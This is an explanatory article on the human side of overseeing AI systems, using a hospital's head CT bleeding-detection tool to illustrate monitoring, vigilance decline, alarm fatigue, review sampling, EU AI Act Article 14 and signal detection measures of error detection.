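# The activities that make up human oversight of AI

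## What an overseer of an AI system does

Human oversight of AI means watching an AI system in use and acting when it goes wrong. An overseer is someone an organisation assigns to do this. Overseers are needed because a system that did well in testing before release can later meet unfamiliar inputs, lose accuracy as conditions change, break down in a power cut or come under attack. In medicine, hiring or air traffic control, such problems can seriously harm someone's health or livelihood. Psychologists and engineers studied this kind of work in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits long before modern AI, and much of today's vocabulary comes from them.

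*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, fixed criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to name the person, train them and give the role a place in its structure. A nurse who happens to notice an odd result has done something useful but has not carried out oversight in this sense. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe.

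### Six activities in one hospital

Drawing on earlier research, Gaube and colleagues divide an overseer's work into six activities. In one of their examples, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for acute bleeding on CT scans of the head (X-ray images taken in slices). The tool highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or an emergency doctor then reviews the images and the tool's flags and decides on treatment, often under time pressure. The patient may suffer if the doctors miss a bleed, find it late or treat one that is not there.

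| Activity | What the overseer wants to know or do | How it could look with the head CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | How the system is behaving, now and over time | A safety officer checks each week how many scans the tool flags and how often radiologists disagree with it |
| Detecting inaccurate outputs | Whether this particular output is wrong | A radiologist sees that the highlighted region is calcium and not blood |
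| Recognising failures | Whether the system has stopped working properly | After a scanner update, the tool gives almost every scan the same low score |
| Spotting malicious manipulation | Whether someone has tampered with the system or its inputs | An image on its way from the scanner to the tool has lost a visible bleed |
| Judging fairness | Whether the outputs treat people justly | The tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another |
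| Intervening | How to stop or limit the harm | The radiologist rewrites the report, or the clinical lead suspends the tool |

Gaube and colleagues treat two of the six activities, monitoring and intervening, as the basic processes of oversight. The other four differ mainly in the kind of problem the overseer is looking for, and these problems can be hard to tell apart from a single scan. If the tool misses a bleed, that could be the occasional error that any statistical tool makes, the first sign of a fault, the work of an intruder, or one of many misses in the same group of patients. The radiologist sees an unflagged bleed in every case, but the remedies have little in common, because correcting one report doesn't fix a broken data feed or remove an intruder from the network.

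The overseer needs cues to decide between such explanations. A cue is any information suggesting that something may be wrong, such as an unusual spread of scores or a clash between the tool's output and a trusted outside measurement. In Gaube and colleagues' account, the overseer gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. The account borrows from signal detection theory, a psychological model of how people pick out signals from noise.

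### Two layers and a loop

Gaube and colleagues call the work done with the AI system the task layer, and the separate work of watching and correcting it the oversight layer. In the hospital, the task layer contains the job of finding an acute bleed and giving a diagnosis, the AI tool, the doctors who use it, and the clinical protocols and computer systems around them.

The oversight layer is structured much like the task layer. Its task is to correct diagnostic errors and repair problems in the workflow. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change over time in the system's inputs or performance. They may have their own software that logs diagnoses for audit or flags probable mistakes. The layer's organisation covers how much time they have to review outputs, who is accountable for what, and how front-line radiologists reach the senior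 radiologist. The oversight layer always needs people but can do without special software, whereas the task layer could run almost without people if a hospital let the tool sort scans automatically.

These layers consist of roles, so one person can work in both. A radiologist works in the task layer when reading a scan with the tool's help, and carries out oversight when overriding a false alarm and reporting that false alarms have become common.

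The overseer works in a loop, an idea Gaube and colleagues take from cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. The overseer monitors the task layer, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, decides what to do, and intervenes or leaves things alone. An intervention changes the task layer and therefore what the overseer sees next. The loop can be very short. On a single scan, the radiologist notices a false negative (a bleed the tool has missed), judges it a danger to the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the report.

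Over weeks, the same steps involve more people. A dashboard shows trends in the tool's errors. The clinical safety officer reviews these trends and considers how they could affect patients, who may get too much or too little treatment. A radiology governance committee then limits the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions, informs the digital health team and reports the problem to the vendor.

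Because the work runs at such different speeds, Gaube and colleagues split the oversight layer further, into at least three:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs as they occur. A radiologist who corrects the AI-generated report on one patient is doing this.
- Systemic oversight deals with the system's behaviour over many cases. A developer who finds drift and retrains the model is doing this, and so is a manager who changes how the staff use the tool.
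- Compliance oversight deals with whether the system and its users meet legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer might read patients' reports and order the developer to retrain the model.

The boundary of the compliance layer is slightly unclear. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but their own example, an officer who acts on patient reports, seems slower than that. The division into layers is still useful because it shows that the person at the screen cannot do some oversight activities. For example, nobody can tell from one scan whether the tool serves two groups of patients equally well, because that requires aggregate data, often from weeks of use. Communication between layers matters for the same reason. A radiologist who meets a risk she cannot deal with herself can pass it on to someone with more knowledge or authority,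 which is called escalation.

Definitions of successful oversight also vary. Gaube and colleagues set out three standards, each harder to meet than the last. Handover requires the person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires the person to find inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to reject wrong outputs and accept right ones well enough that person and system together do better than either alone. A radiology department could meet the handover standard by reading scans unaided whenever the tool is down. To meet the far harder standard of synergy, its radiologists would have to overrule the tool mainly when it is wrong.

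### Where the list comes from

Most of the list is decades old. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a 1983 workshop about how to study people who supervise automatic machinery. It uses the term "supervisory control" for the work of a person who gives a computer its starting conditions, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and machinery. Its simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing.

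In their account, the supervisor works in a cycle of five steps. The supervisor plans what the computer should control and when to shut it down, then instructs the computer by programming those plans into it. While the automation runs, the supervisor monitors it and makes small adjustments, and intervenes by interrupting the automatic control to stop a task or handle an emergency. The supervisor then learns from the experience in order to plan better. Feedback is almost immediate during monitoring and adjustment, slower between intervening and instructing, and takes much longer between learning and planning. The distinction between the real-time and systemic layers of the 2026 framework is based on a similar difference in speed.

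In *Automation*, Sheridan later listed six functions, with diagnosing problems as a separate item between monitoring and intervening. Telling an inaccurate output from a failure or an attack is an example of diagnosis. The six activities of 2026 do not include planning, instructing or learning as separate activities. Sheridan's supervisor runs the machine, whereas an overseer of AI often watches a system that other people have built and configured. Some of the planning, instructing and learning happens in the systemic layer, where people retrain or redesign the system based on what has gone wrong.

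In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described two kinds of task that automation leaves to the operators of process plants and flight decks. The operator monitors whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, either calls a more experienced operator (now called escalation) or takes over. Taking over is hard because it requires manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to work out what went wrong. Bainbridge believed that designers often gave little thought to this mix of tasks. They automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest, which could be an arbitrary collection.

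Bainbridge also saw a difficulty in checking a computer. A computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person and take more factors into account, so an operator cannot confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions are acceptable. A radiologist with a bleeding score is in roughly the same position. She cannot retrace the calculation, so she looks at the scan and judges whether the score makes sense. Bainbridge also asked whose decision should stand when the two differ, if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough. This objection is somewhat weaker in the head CT case, since the radiologist may know things about the patient that the tool does not, but it still applies.

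McBride, Rogers and Fisk reviewed research on how people deal with automation that errs, and divided "error management" into detecting, understanding and correcting errors. Understanding corresponds to Sheridan's diagnosing. Gaube and colleagues cite all three lines of work, and their list fairly clearly draws on them. They add malicious manipulation and fairness, neither of which appears by name in the older lists. This is probably because an autopilot or a boiler controller does not sort people into groups, while a hiring or diagnostic system may treat some groups worse than others. Attackers can also mislead machine-learning systems in a new way, by making small changes to an input.

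### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as certain systems used in employment or biometric identification. The rule is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, as the Commission's website presents the amended Act. Most of the article concerns design. The provider, who develops the system or has it developed, must supply it to the deployer, the organisation that uses it, in a form that lets overseers do five things "as appropriate and proportionate". Under Article 14(4) they must be able to:

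- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide against using the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
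- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Much of this matches the six activities. Point (a) covers monitoring and the recognition of failures, and points (d) and (e) cover intervention in some detail. Point (b) has no counterpart among the six, because it concerns the overseer's own habits of mind. None of the five points mentions manipulation or fairness by name. A lawyer could argue that both are covered, because an overseer might notice tampering as an anomaly and Article 14(2) includes the protection of fundamental rights among the aims of oversight. But none of the points expressly requires a provider to show overseers how the system's errors are distributed across groups of people, and overseers can hardly judge fairness without that information.

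Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act start to apply on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in products already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I start on 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says these dates govern sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 14 is in section 2. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, set the dates. Its recitals cite delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance among the reasons for changing the Act.

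### Where the lists disagree

Almost everyone who writes about oversight includes watching and stepping in. The borders are another matter.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. An organisation may also ask that person to monitor the system's performance or make engineering decisions, but the paper does not count those tasks as oversight. Under this definition, the clinical safety officer who tracks drift in the CT tool is not doing oversight, although Gaube and colleagues use that officer as an example of oversight staff. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-wrote both papers, so the wider definition does not come from a competing group of researchers.

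A wider view of oversight, which includes following the system's performance, seems easier to work with. Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's parameters to improve its results among the ways an overseer can exert influence, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that sensibly without knowing how well the system is performing.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines the terms differently. It uses "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, "oversight" for either review after the fact or policy and governance, and "supervision" for control and oversight together. Under these definitions, a radiologist who stops a wrong report before it reaches the ward would be exercising control, and a senior radiologist who audits last month's reports would be doing oversight. Manheim and Homewood acknowledge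 that the classification can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. A quality inspector at the end of an automated production line may count as an overseer of the line or as part of it, and they leave that choice to management, provided that management records how the supervision works.

People also disagree about the phrase "human in the loop", which is often applied to almost any arrangement that includes a person. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a test based on cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. On an older scale of automation, the computer acts only with human approval at level 5, while at level 6 it acts unless a human vetoes the action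 within a limited time. On that scale, this is one more step towards automation, but for Baum and Laux the person's role changes in kind between the two levels.

Baum and Laux argue that a person acting as an overseer is always on the loop. An overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. Someone who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgment, is in the loop but is not an overseer. If a hospital cannot release a CT report without a radiologist's signature, signing is a required step that does not by itself make the radiologist an overseer. She may be one as well, since Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles. They warn that this combination is awkward, because the person who runs a process has less distance from it and may be more prone to automation bias.

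Watching without acting is hard to classify under a causal test, because an on-the-loop overseer who lets a correct output pass has made no difference to it. Baum and Laux still consider such watching a large part of good oversight, because the overseer would have stopped a faulty output. They also extend the on-the-loop role in time, so that a person may intervene as the system runs, review its behaviour later and change how it works in future, or set limits in advance. Their example of setting limits is a car whose emergency brake acts too fast for anyone to correct, but whose sensitivity a person can adjust in advance. Setting limits restores some of the planning that Sheridan assigned to the supervisor and that the six-part list leaves out.

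Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Baum and Laux read as a demand for people on the loop, also contains at least one duty to put people in the loop. Article 14(5) forbids deployers of remote biometric identification systems to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, except where EU or national law finds this requirement disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. By Baum and Laux's own test, this confirmation is a gate because it must come before any action.

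The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price question a more basic assumption, that the person is there to catch errors. They distinguish several roles for a human in the loop, including preserving the dignity of the people a decision affects. A patient may want a doctor to decide about her brain surgery even if the tool would have reached the same answer. None of the six activities describes what the doctor does for her. Gaube and colleagues mention degrading outcomes among the risks of AI, so they could perhaps include this role, but only by treating a decision without a human as a harm in itself.

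## Monitoring the system

Monitoring comes before any verdict on an output. When the clinical safety officer opens the dashboard for the head CT tool on a Monday morning, she is gathering cues, and in most weeks none of them will call for action. Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring: the right information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. If any of these fails, the cue is lost. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 73% of cues are available, noticed and correctly interpreted.

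### From a cue to a suspicion

Some cues come from the system itself. A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely an output is to be right, a log is an automatic record of inputs and outputs, and an alert is a message that software sends when a measure crosses a preset limit. Other cues come from outside benchmarks, such as what a surgeon found during an operation.

Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring suffers when cues are hidden, delayed or spread over several systems. With the head CT tool, this could happen in quite ordinary ways:

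| Cue | Hidden | Late | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | The radiologist's screen shows the flag but no score | The score appears after she has signed the report | The vendor's server stores the scores, and the hospital's archive stores the diagnoses |
| Log | The vendor gives the hospital no access | The IT department exports it once a month | Scanner, tool and archive keep separate logs, and their clocks disagree |
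| Alert | Someone muted it during a busy week | It compares weekly averages, so a fault can run for days before it sounds | It goes to an IT mailbox that no radiologist reads |
| Outside benchmark | Nobody records what the surgeon found | A follow-up scan settles the diagnosis three days later | The patient moved to another hospital, which holds the result |

Whether a cue comes too late depends on who needs it. A follow-up scan three days later can't inform the radiologist's decision about that patient, but it may be the best evidence the safety officer gets of how often the tool is right.

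An overseer can also miss a cue that is in plain view. For example, hardly any of the cues on a dashboard with forty graphs are noticeable. Gaube and colleagues mention badly designed interfaces, too little time to look, and gaps in attention, motivation or training as causes. They suggest ranking alerts by priority and training people to look for the cues that matter.

Interpretation is harder to fix with a better screen. Suppose the tool normally flags 8% of scans and last week it flagged 16%. The cause could be a fault, or an icy week in which more people fell and hit their heads. The officer needs to compare the figure with something else, such as the number of bleeds that radiologists confirmed. If that number doubled too, the tool is probably fine. Without such a comparison, she will tend to rely on what she already believes about the tool. Gaube and colleagues list prior beliefs among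 the things that shape interpretation, along with the perceived downsides of intervening.

Confidence scores raise a similar problem. About nine in ten of the scans that the tool scores at 90% should contain a bleed. If only six in ten do, the score will mislead anyone who takes it at face value, and looking at the score more carefully won't reveal the error.

### Watching, reviewing and sampling

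An organisation also has to decide how often someone monitors the system. Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting oversight lists three options: continuous, scheduled, or triggered by an event.

Continuous monitoring makes sense where harm can follow within seconds or minutes, as in air traffic control, but it takes up a person's whole attention. Scheduled review takes less attention and makes patterns easier to see, but faults can go unnoticed between reviews. If the safety officer checks the system every Monday, a fault that starts on Tuesday can do damage for six days before the next review. A review triggered by a complaint or a software update can catch a fault sooner, but only if the trigger works.

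Whoever reviews a busy system usually can't read everything and has to take a sample. The arithmetic is simple and somewhat discouraging. If a share $p$ of outputs is faulty and the reviewer draws $n$ of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one faulty output is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one in 200 outputs is faulty, a reviewer who reads 200 outputs has only a 63% chance of seeing a faulty one. To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewer has to read 598.

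This assumes that the reviewer notices every fault. A reviewer who notices only 70% of them will catch a fault in just 0.35% of outputs, and would need to check 855 outputs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Even a perfect reviewer who finds nothing in 200 outputs can't rule out a fault rate of 1.5%, because at that rate about 5% of such samples would contain no faults.

The 70% noticing rate is an assumption, but an organisation can measure its own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes canaries, known items that someone plants in a system to reveal hidden failures. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted faults, the noticing rate is about 70%, as long as the planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones. The paper also suggests tracking how long reviews take. If people spend less and less time on each item while approving the same share, their attention may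 be fading.

Reviewers can read fewer outputs by focusing on those they expect to be faulty, such as those with low confidence scores. If 2% of those are faulty, reading 149 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. However, such a sample doesn't show how common faults are overall, and it misses outputs where the system was confident but wrong. Combining targeted and random reading seems safer.

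### How long attention lasts

In 1948 the psychologist Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of people watching for rare signals. In one task, they watched a clock-like dial whose hand occasionally made a double step. They caught fewer signals as time went on, and the drop was robust after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of research on it. Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

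Researchers still dispute what declines. Watchers may lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from its background, or their criterion may become stricter, so that they need more evidence before they report anything. In the 1970s the evidence mostly favoured the stricter criterion. A review by Swets found that the criterion grew stricter in study after study, whereas sensitivity often held steady and fell by around 20% when it fell significantly. Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only in tasks that presented events quickly and required people to compare each event with a remembered standard.

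A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them. The average effect size was 0.71, calculated as the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of a watch divided by a measure of the scatter in the data.

Thomson and colleagues then argued that much of this loss could be an artefact. Watchers in modern experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further. When their criterion tightens, only the correct detections drop, which appears as lost sensitivity under the usual formulas. To test the idea, they asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and mixed in some names of animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When they analysed only the responses to targets and to these near misses, they still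 found a stricter criterion but no loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but think it goes too far to reject lost sensitivity in every kind of watch.

Researchers also take seriously a third possibility, that the person stops paying attention entirely for stretches of time. When researchers reanalysed data from one large study with a method that allows for such lapses, the results pointed to lapses instead of lost sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the vigilance decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and say its cause is still unexplained.

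The dispute matters for oversight because the remedies differ. Breaks should help someone who has stopped looking, but they may do less for someone who needs stronger evidence before reporting a fault because faults are rare. On one account that Klein and Feltmate describe, watchers start by overestimating how common the targets are, then report fewer until their reports match the true rate. An overseer of a very reliable system would come to report fewer faults in the same way, and planted faults might slow this.

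These findings come mostly from experiments with flashes, tones and dials, and Klein and Feltmate caution against applying them directly to real workplaces. An experiment closer to real supervision shows how much the set-up matters. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 18 people who supervised a simulated aircraft as it steered around obstacles. The simulator chose the wrong direction in 40% of trials. In every trial, it froze until the participant had judged the choice correct or wrong, and then the screen showed how the manoeuvre had turned out. Over two sessions of about 75 minutes each, participants judged 97.6% of trials correctly, and their accuracy did not decline. Yet their boredom rose from 4.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale, and they reported being much sleepier.

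So people can supervise accurately even when bored and drowsy, at least when errors are frequent, they have to respond to every case, and they get immediate feedback. Few overseers of a good AI system work under those conditions. Somon and colleagues chose the high error rate because they needed enough errors for their brain recordings.

When a machine rarely errs and runs on its own, its supervisors face a wider set of difficulties, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, describe it as a combination of lost awareness of what the system is doing, too much reliance on it, falling vigilance and worse performance. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports something similar from interviews with people about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Their attention often drifted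 while the agent worked. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some participants deliberately watched less closely when the stakes were low or time was short, but others noticed only later that they had stopped checking.

Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that training and willpower can't eliminate lapses in attention, because even military personnel and experienced meditators have them. They want designers to build systems around this limit. Mackworth tried to improve performance by urging people on and failed, which fits their argument.

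### When alarms take over the watching

An obvious way to work around the limit is to have software watch the system and alert a person when something looks wrong. Hospitals do this with bedside monitors, and their experience shows that the approach has risks.

For a study published in 2017, researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia analysed 551 hours of video covering 100 patients and 38 nurses, together with time-stamped data from the alarm network. The monitors sounded 11,745 alarms, about 21 for every hour of video. Becker's Hospital Review reported that only 50 of them needed action, so a nurse who assumed that any given alarm needed none would have been right more than 99% of the time. This makes the adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes less worrying than it first appears.

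When people learn to ignore alarms in this way, hospital staff call it alarm fatigue. Very short alarms seem to be a large part of the problem. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less and so probably didn't reflect a lasting decline in the baby's condition. Newer devices haven't removed the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in four, and in some cases staff had switched the alarms off.

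Alarm fatigue has at least two possible explanations, which call for different designs. People may have too much information to sort through, or they may get used to an alert they have seen many times. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians, who had received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per patient visit. It also fell by 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall over the months, although it should have if clinicians were merely getting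 used to them.

The study was observational, and a clinician who declines a reminder may have read it and had a good reason. Still, the findings suggest that an organisation would do better to remove repeated alerts than to change how old ones look.

Security teams who watch for intruders on computer networks also receive more alerts than they can handle. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming for the most severe ones and relying too heavily on the software's severity scores. Each habit saves time but leaves analysts liable to miss some threats. With an alarm system, overseers can therefore miss a problem because the rules filtered it out, rather than because they failed to notice it.

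### Designing the work for the person

Overseers need a reason to keep monitoring a system, even when they are well rested and have good alarms. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had grading experience in computer science or psychology. The participants oversaw an AI system that had graded two exercises with 41 answers each. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

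Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing the marks, before concluding that this was hopeless. One participant blamed the layout, which looked so much like a stack of exams that people fell back on old habits. When the groups sketched better interfaces, they added filters, groups of similar answers and confidence scores, so that they could start where the AI was least certain. Two groups deliberately left out a button for accepting or rejecting each answer, because it would have drawn them back into regrading. In the aircraft simulator, people had to give a verdict on every case, and accuracy was high. But with hundreds of outputs and little time, the same requirement would make people redo the work that the AI was supposed to take over.

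The workshops lasted only a few hours. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors in a university statistics course for three months to see what oversight is like as a regular job. The course's 159 students worked on exercises with an AI learning assistant in a chat window. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week, look for undesirable behaviour by the assistant and write feedback on it. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

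The students produced 2,493 interactions, so the tutors reviewed a sample. Eight tutors who each read five conversations a week cover 40. If they choose at random without repeats, a fault that affects 0.5% of conversations has an 18% chance of appearing in their sample in a given week and about a 91% chance over twelve weeks. That may be acceptable for clumsy hints in a statistics course, but it would be far too slow for anything dangerous.

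The tutors didn't find the workload excessive, and they had plenty of freedom in how they did the work. They disliked the repetition, the distance from the students, and the lack of any visible result. One tutor called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback before letting it affect students, so for two months the feedback changed nothing in the assistant.

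The tutors also didn't know what they were aiming for. One noticed that they had judged something a problem in one chat and seen it the opposite way in another. The third precondition fails here because the tutor has read the conversation closely but has no agreed standard for interpreting it. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show tutors where they disagree, but that someone responsible for the assistant has to choose the standard.

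In week 9 the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What it did | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation Filter | Let tutors select chats by criteria such as length | One of the two most valued; tutors could pick more interesting chats, though the work stayed repetitive |
| Peer Sharing | Let tutors post a chat with a comment for the others | The other favourite; it created a sense of community |
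| Feedback Inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| AI Behaviour Change | Used the tutors' feedback for a single revision of the assistant's standing instructions | Made the purpose clearer, but tutors still doubted that their later feedback mattered |
| Student Messaging | Let tutors write to the student concerned | Allowed more direct help, but students couldn't reply |
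| Save-For-Later | Let tutors set a chat aside | Tutors said little about it; one used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |

Between the two workshops, the tutors' sense of mastery rose for all but one, whose rating stayed the same. Only one tutor reported a stronger sense of connection to other people. The rest rated it the same or lower than before, although the tutors praised Peer Sharing in discussion. Faas and colleagues suspect that the feature made tutors more aware of what had been missing.

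These results are suggestive at best, since the study had eight tutors who used the new interface for only about three weeks. It also looked at how the work felt and didn't test whether the tutors found more of the assistant's mistakes. The popular filter may cause them to miss some. Tutors who choose the chats they find interesting no longer read a random sample, so a fault confined to short, dull conversations could go unread all semester. A course could keep the filter and reduce this risk by assigning, say, two of the five weekly conversations at random.

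## Detecting inaccurate outputs

When a radiologist opens a scan that the tool has scored, she has to decide whether the tool is wrong about this patient, and she can seldom be sure. A bright patch near the skull might be calcium or blood. How much doubt she needs before she overrules the tool matters as much as how well she reads scans. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight can work only if people detect errors reliably. They propose studying this with signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers also use. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. Inaccuracy is the simpler case because a later scan or an operation can usually settle whether there was a bleed, whereas unfairness depends on the standard of fairness chosen.

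### Four outcomes and two measures

The output can be wrong or right, and the overseer can object to it or accept it:

| | Overseer objects | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is right | False alarm | Correct rejection |

"Correct rejection" is a confusing name here, because the overseer accepts the output. What she rejects is the idea that it is wrong.

The hit rate, $H$, is the share of wrong outputs that she objects to, and the false alarm rate, $FA$, is the share of correct outputs that she objects to. The theory assumes that each output gives her an impression of wrongness of a certain strength. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so a correct output sometimes looks worse than a wrong one. She objects whenever the impression exceeds her threshold. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves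 of equal width, the two rates reveal how far apart the curves are and where she has put the threshold:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves, and a value of zero means she can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, $c$, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between the curves. She needs fairly strong evidence before she objects if it is positive, and objects readily if it is negative.

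*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows why the percentage of correct answers isn't enough. Two people take a memory test in which half the faces are old and half are new. The first gets 84% of both kinds right. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old, which makes 74% correct overall. Both can tell old faces from new equally well ($d'$ is 2.0 for each), but the second person says "old" more readily ($c$ is about −1 instead of 0).

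Wixted also warns against testing people on only one kind of item, which he calls a surprisingly common mistake. An organisation that checks its overseers with planted faults alone would be making it. The reviewer who noticed 70% of the planted faults, for example, has a $d'$ of about 2.2 if she objects to 5% of correct outputs, but only 0.5 if she objects to half of them. So the test has to include correct outputs too, and enough of both kinds, because the formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. (The usual repair for a reviewer who catches all of $N$ faults is to enter her hit rate as $1 - 0.5/N$.)

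*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring checking tasks this way when employers test how well people work with AI. It points out that someone can know that language models make things up and still miss a fabrication in their own work under time pressure.

### A thousand scans

Suppose the head CT tool gives a yes-or-no answer on 1,000 scans and gets 20 wrong. The radiologist who checks it has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. Her $d'$ is 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.17, and her $c$ is about 0.56.

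| | She objects | She accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Tool is right | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Her verdict is correct on 945 of the 1,000 scans. But if the hospital reverses the tool's answer every time she objects, 55 answers will be wrong, compared with 20 without her. Those 55 are the 6 errors she missed and the 49 correct answers she objected to. Only 22% of her objections are justified, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, and objections to even a small share of them outnumber the errors she catches. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the research, also notes that oversight can introduce errors into accurate outputs.

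With these two rates, her objections reduce the number of wrong answers only if the tool is wrong on more than one scan in 15. A radiologist who reduced errors with a mediocre tool can therefore cause more errors than she prevents when the hospital buys a better one, even though she reads scans as well as before.

She could respond by objecting less often. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the threshold that produces the most correct answers. If $p$ is the base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong, it is

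$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For the radiologist, this comes to $\ln(49)/2.17$, or about 1.79. At this strict threshold, she catches only about 24% of the errors, roughly 5 of the 20, and overturns about 2 correct answers. About 17 answers end up wrong, only slightly fewer than the 20 with no overseer. If all mistakes are equally bad, this is the best she can do with her present sensitivity.

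The mistakes are not equally bad, and Maniscalco and colleagues stress that a threshold can be optimal only for a particular goal. A missed bleed can kill the patient, while a needless objection may take up five minutes of a colleague's time. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* describes the same imbalance in software that recognises pills, where a false alarm causes a minor disruption and a miss can lead to a dispensing error.

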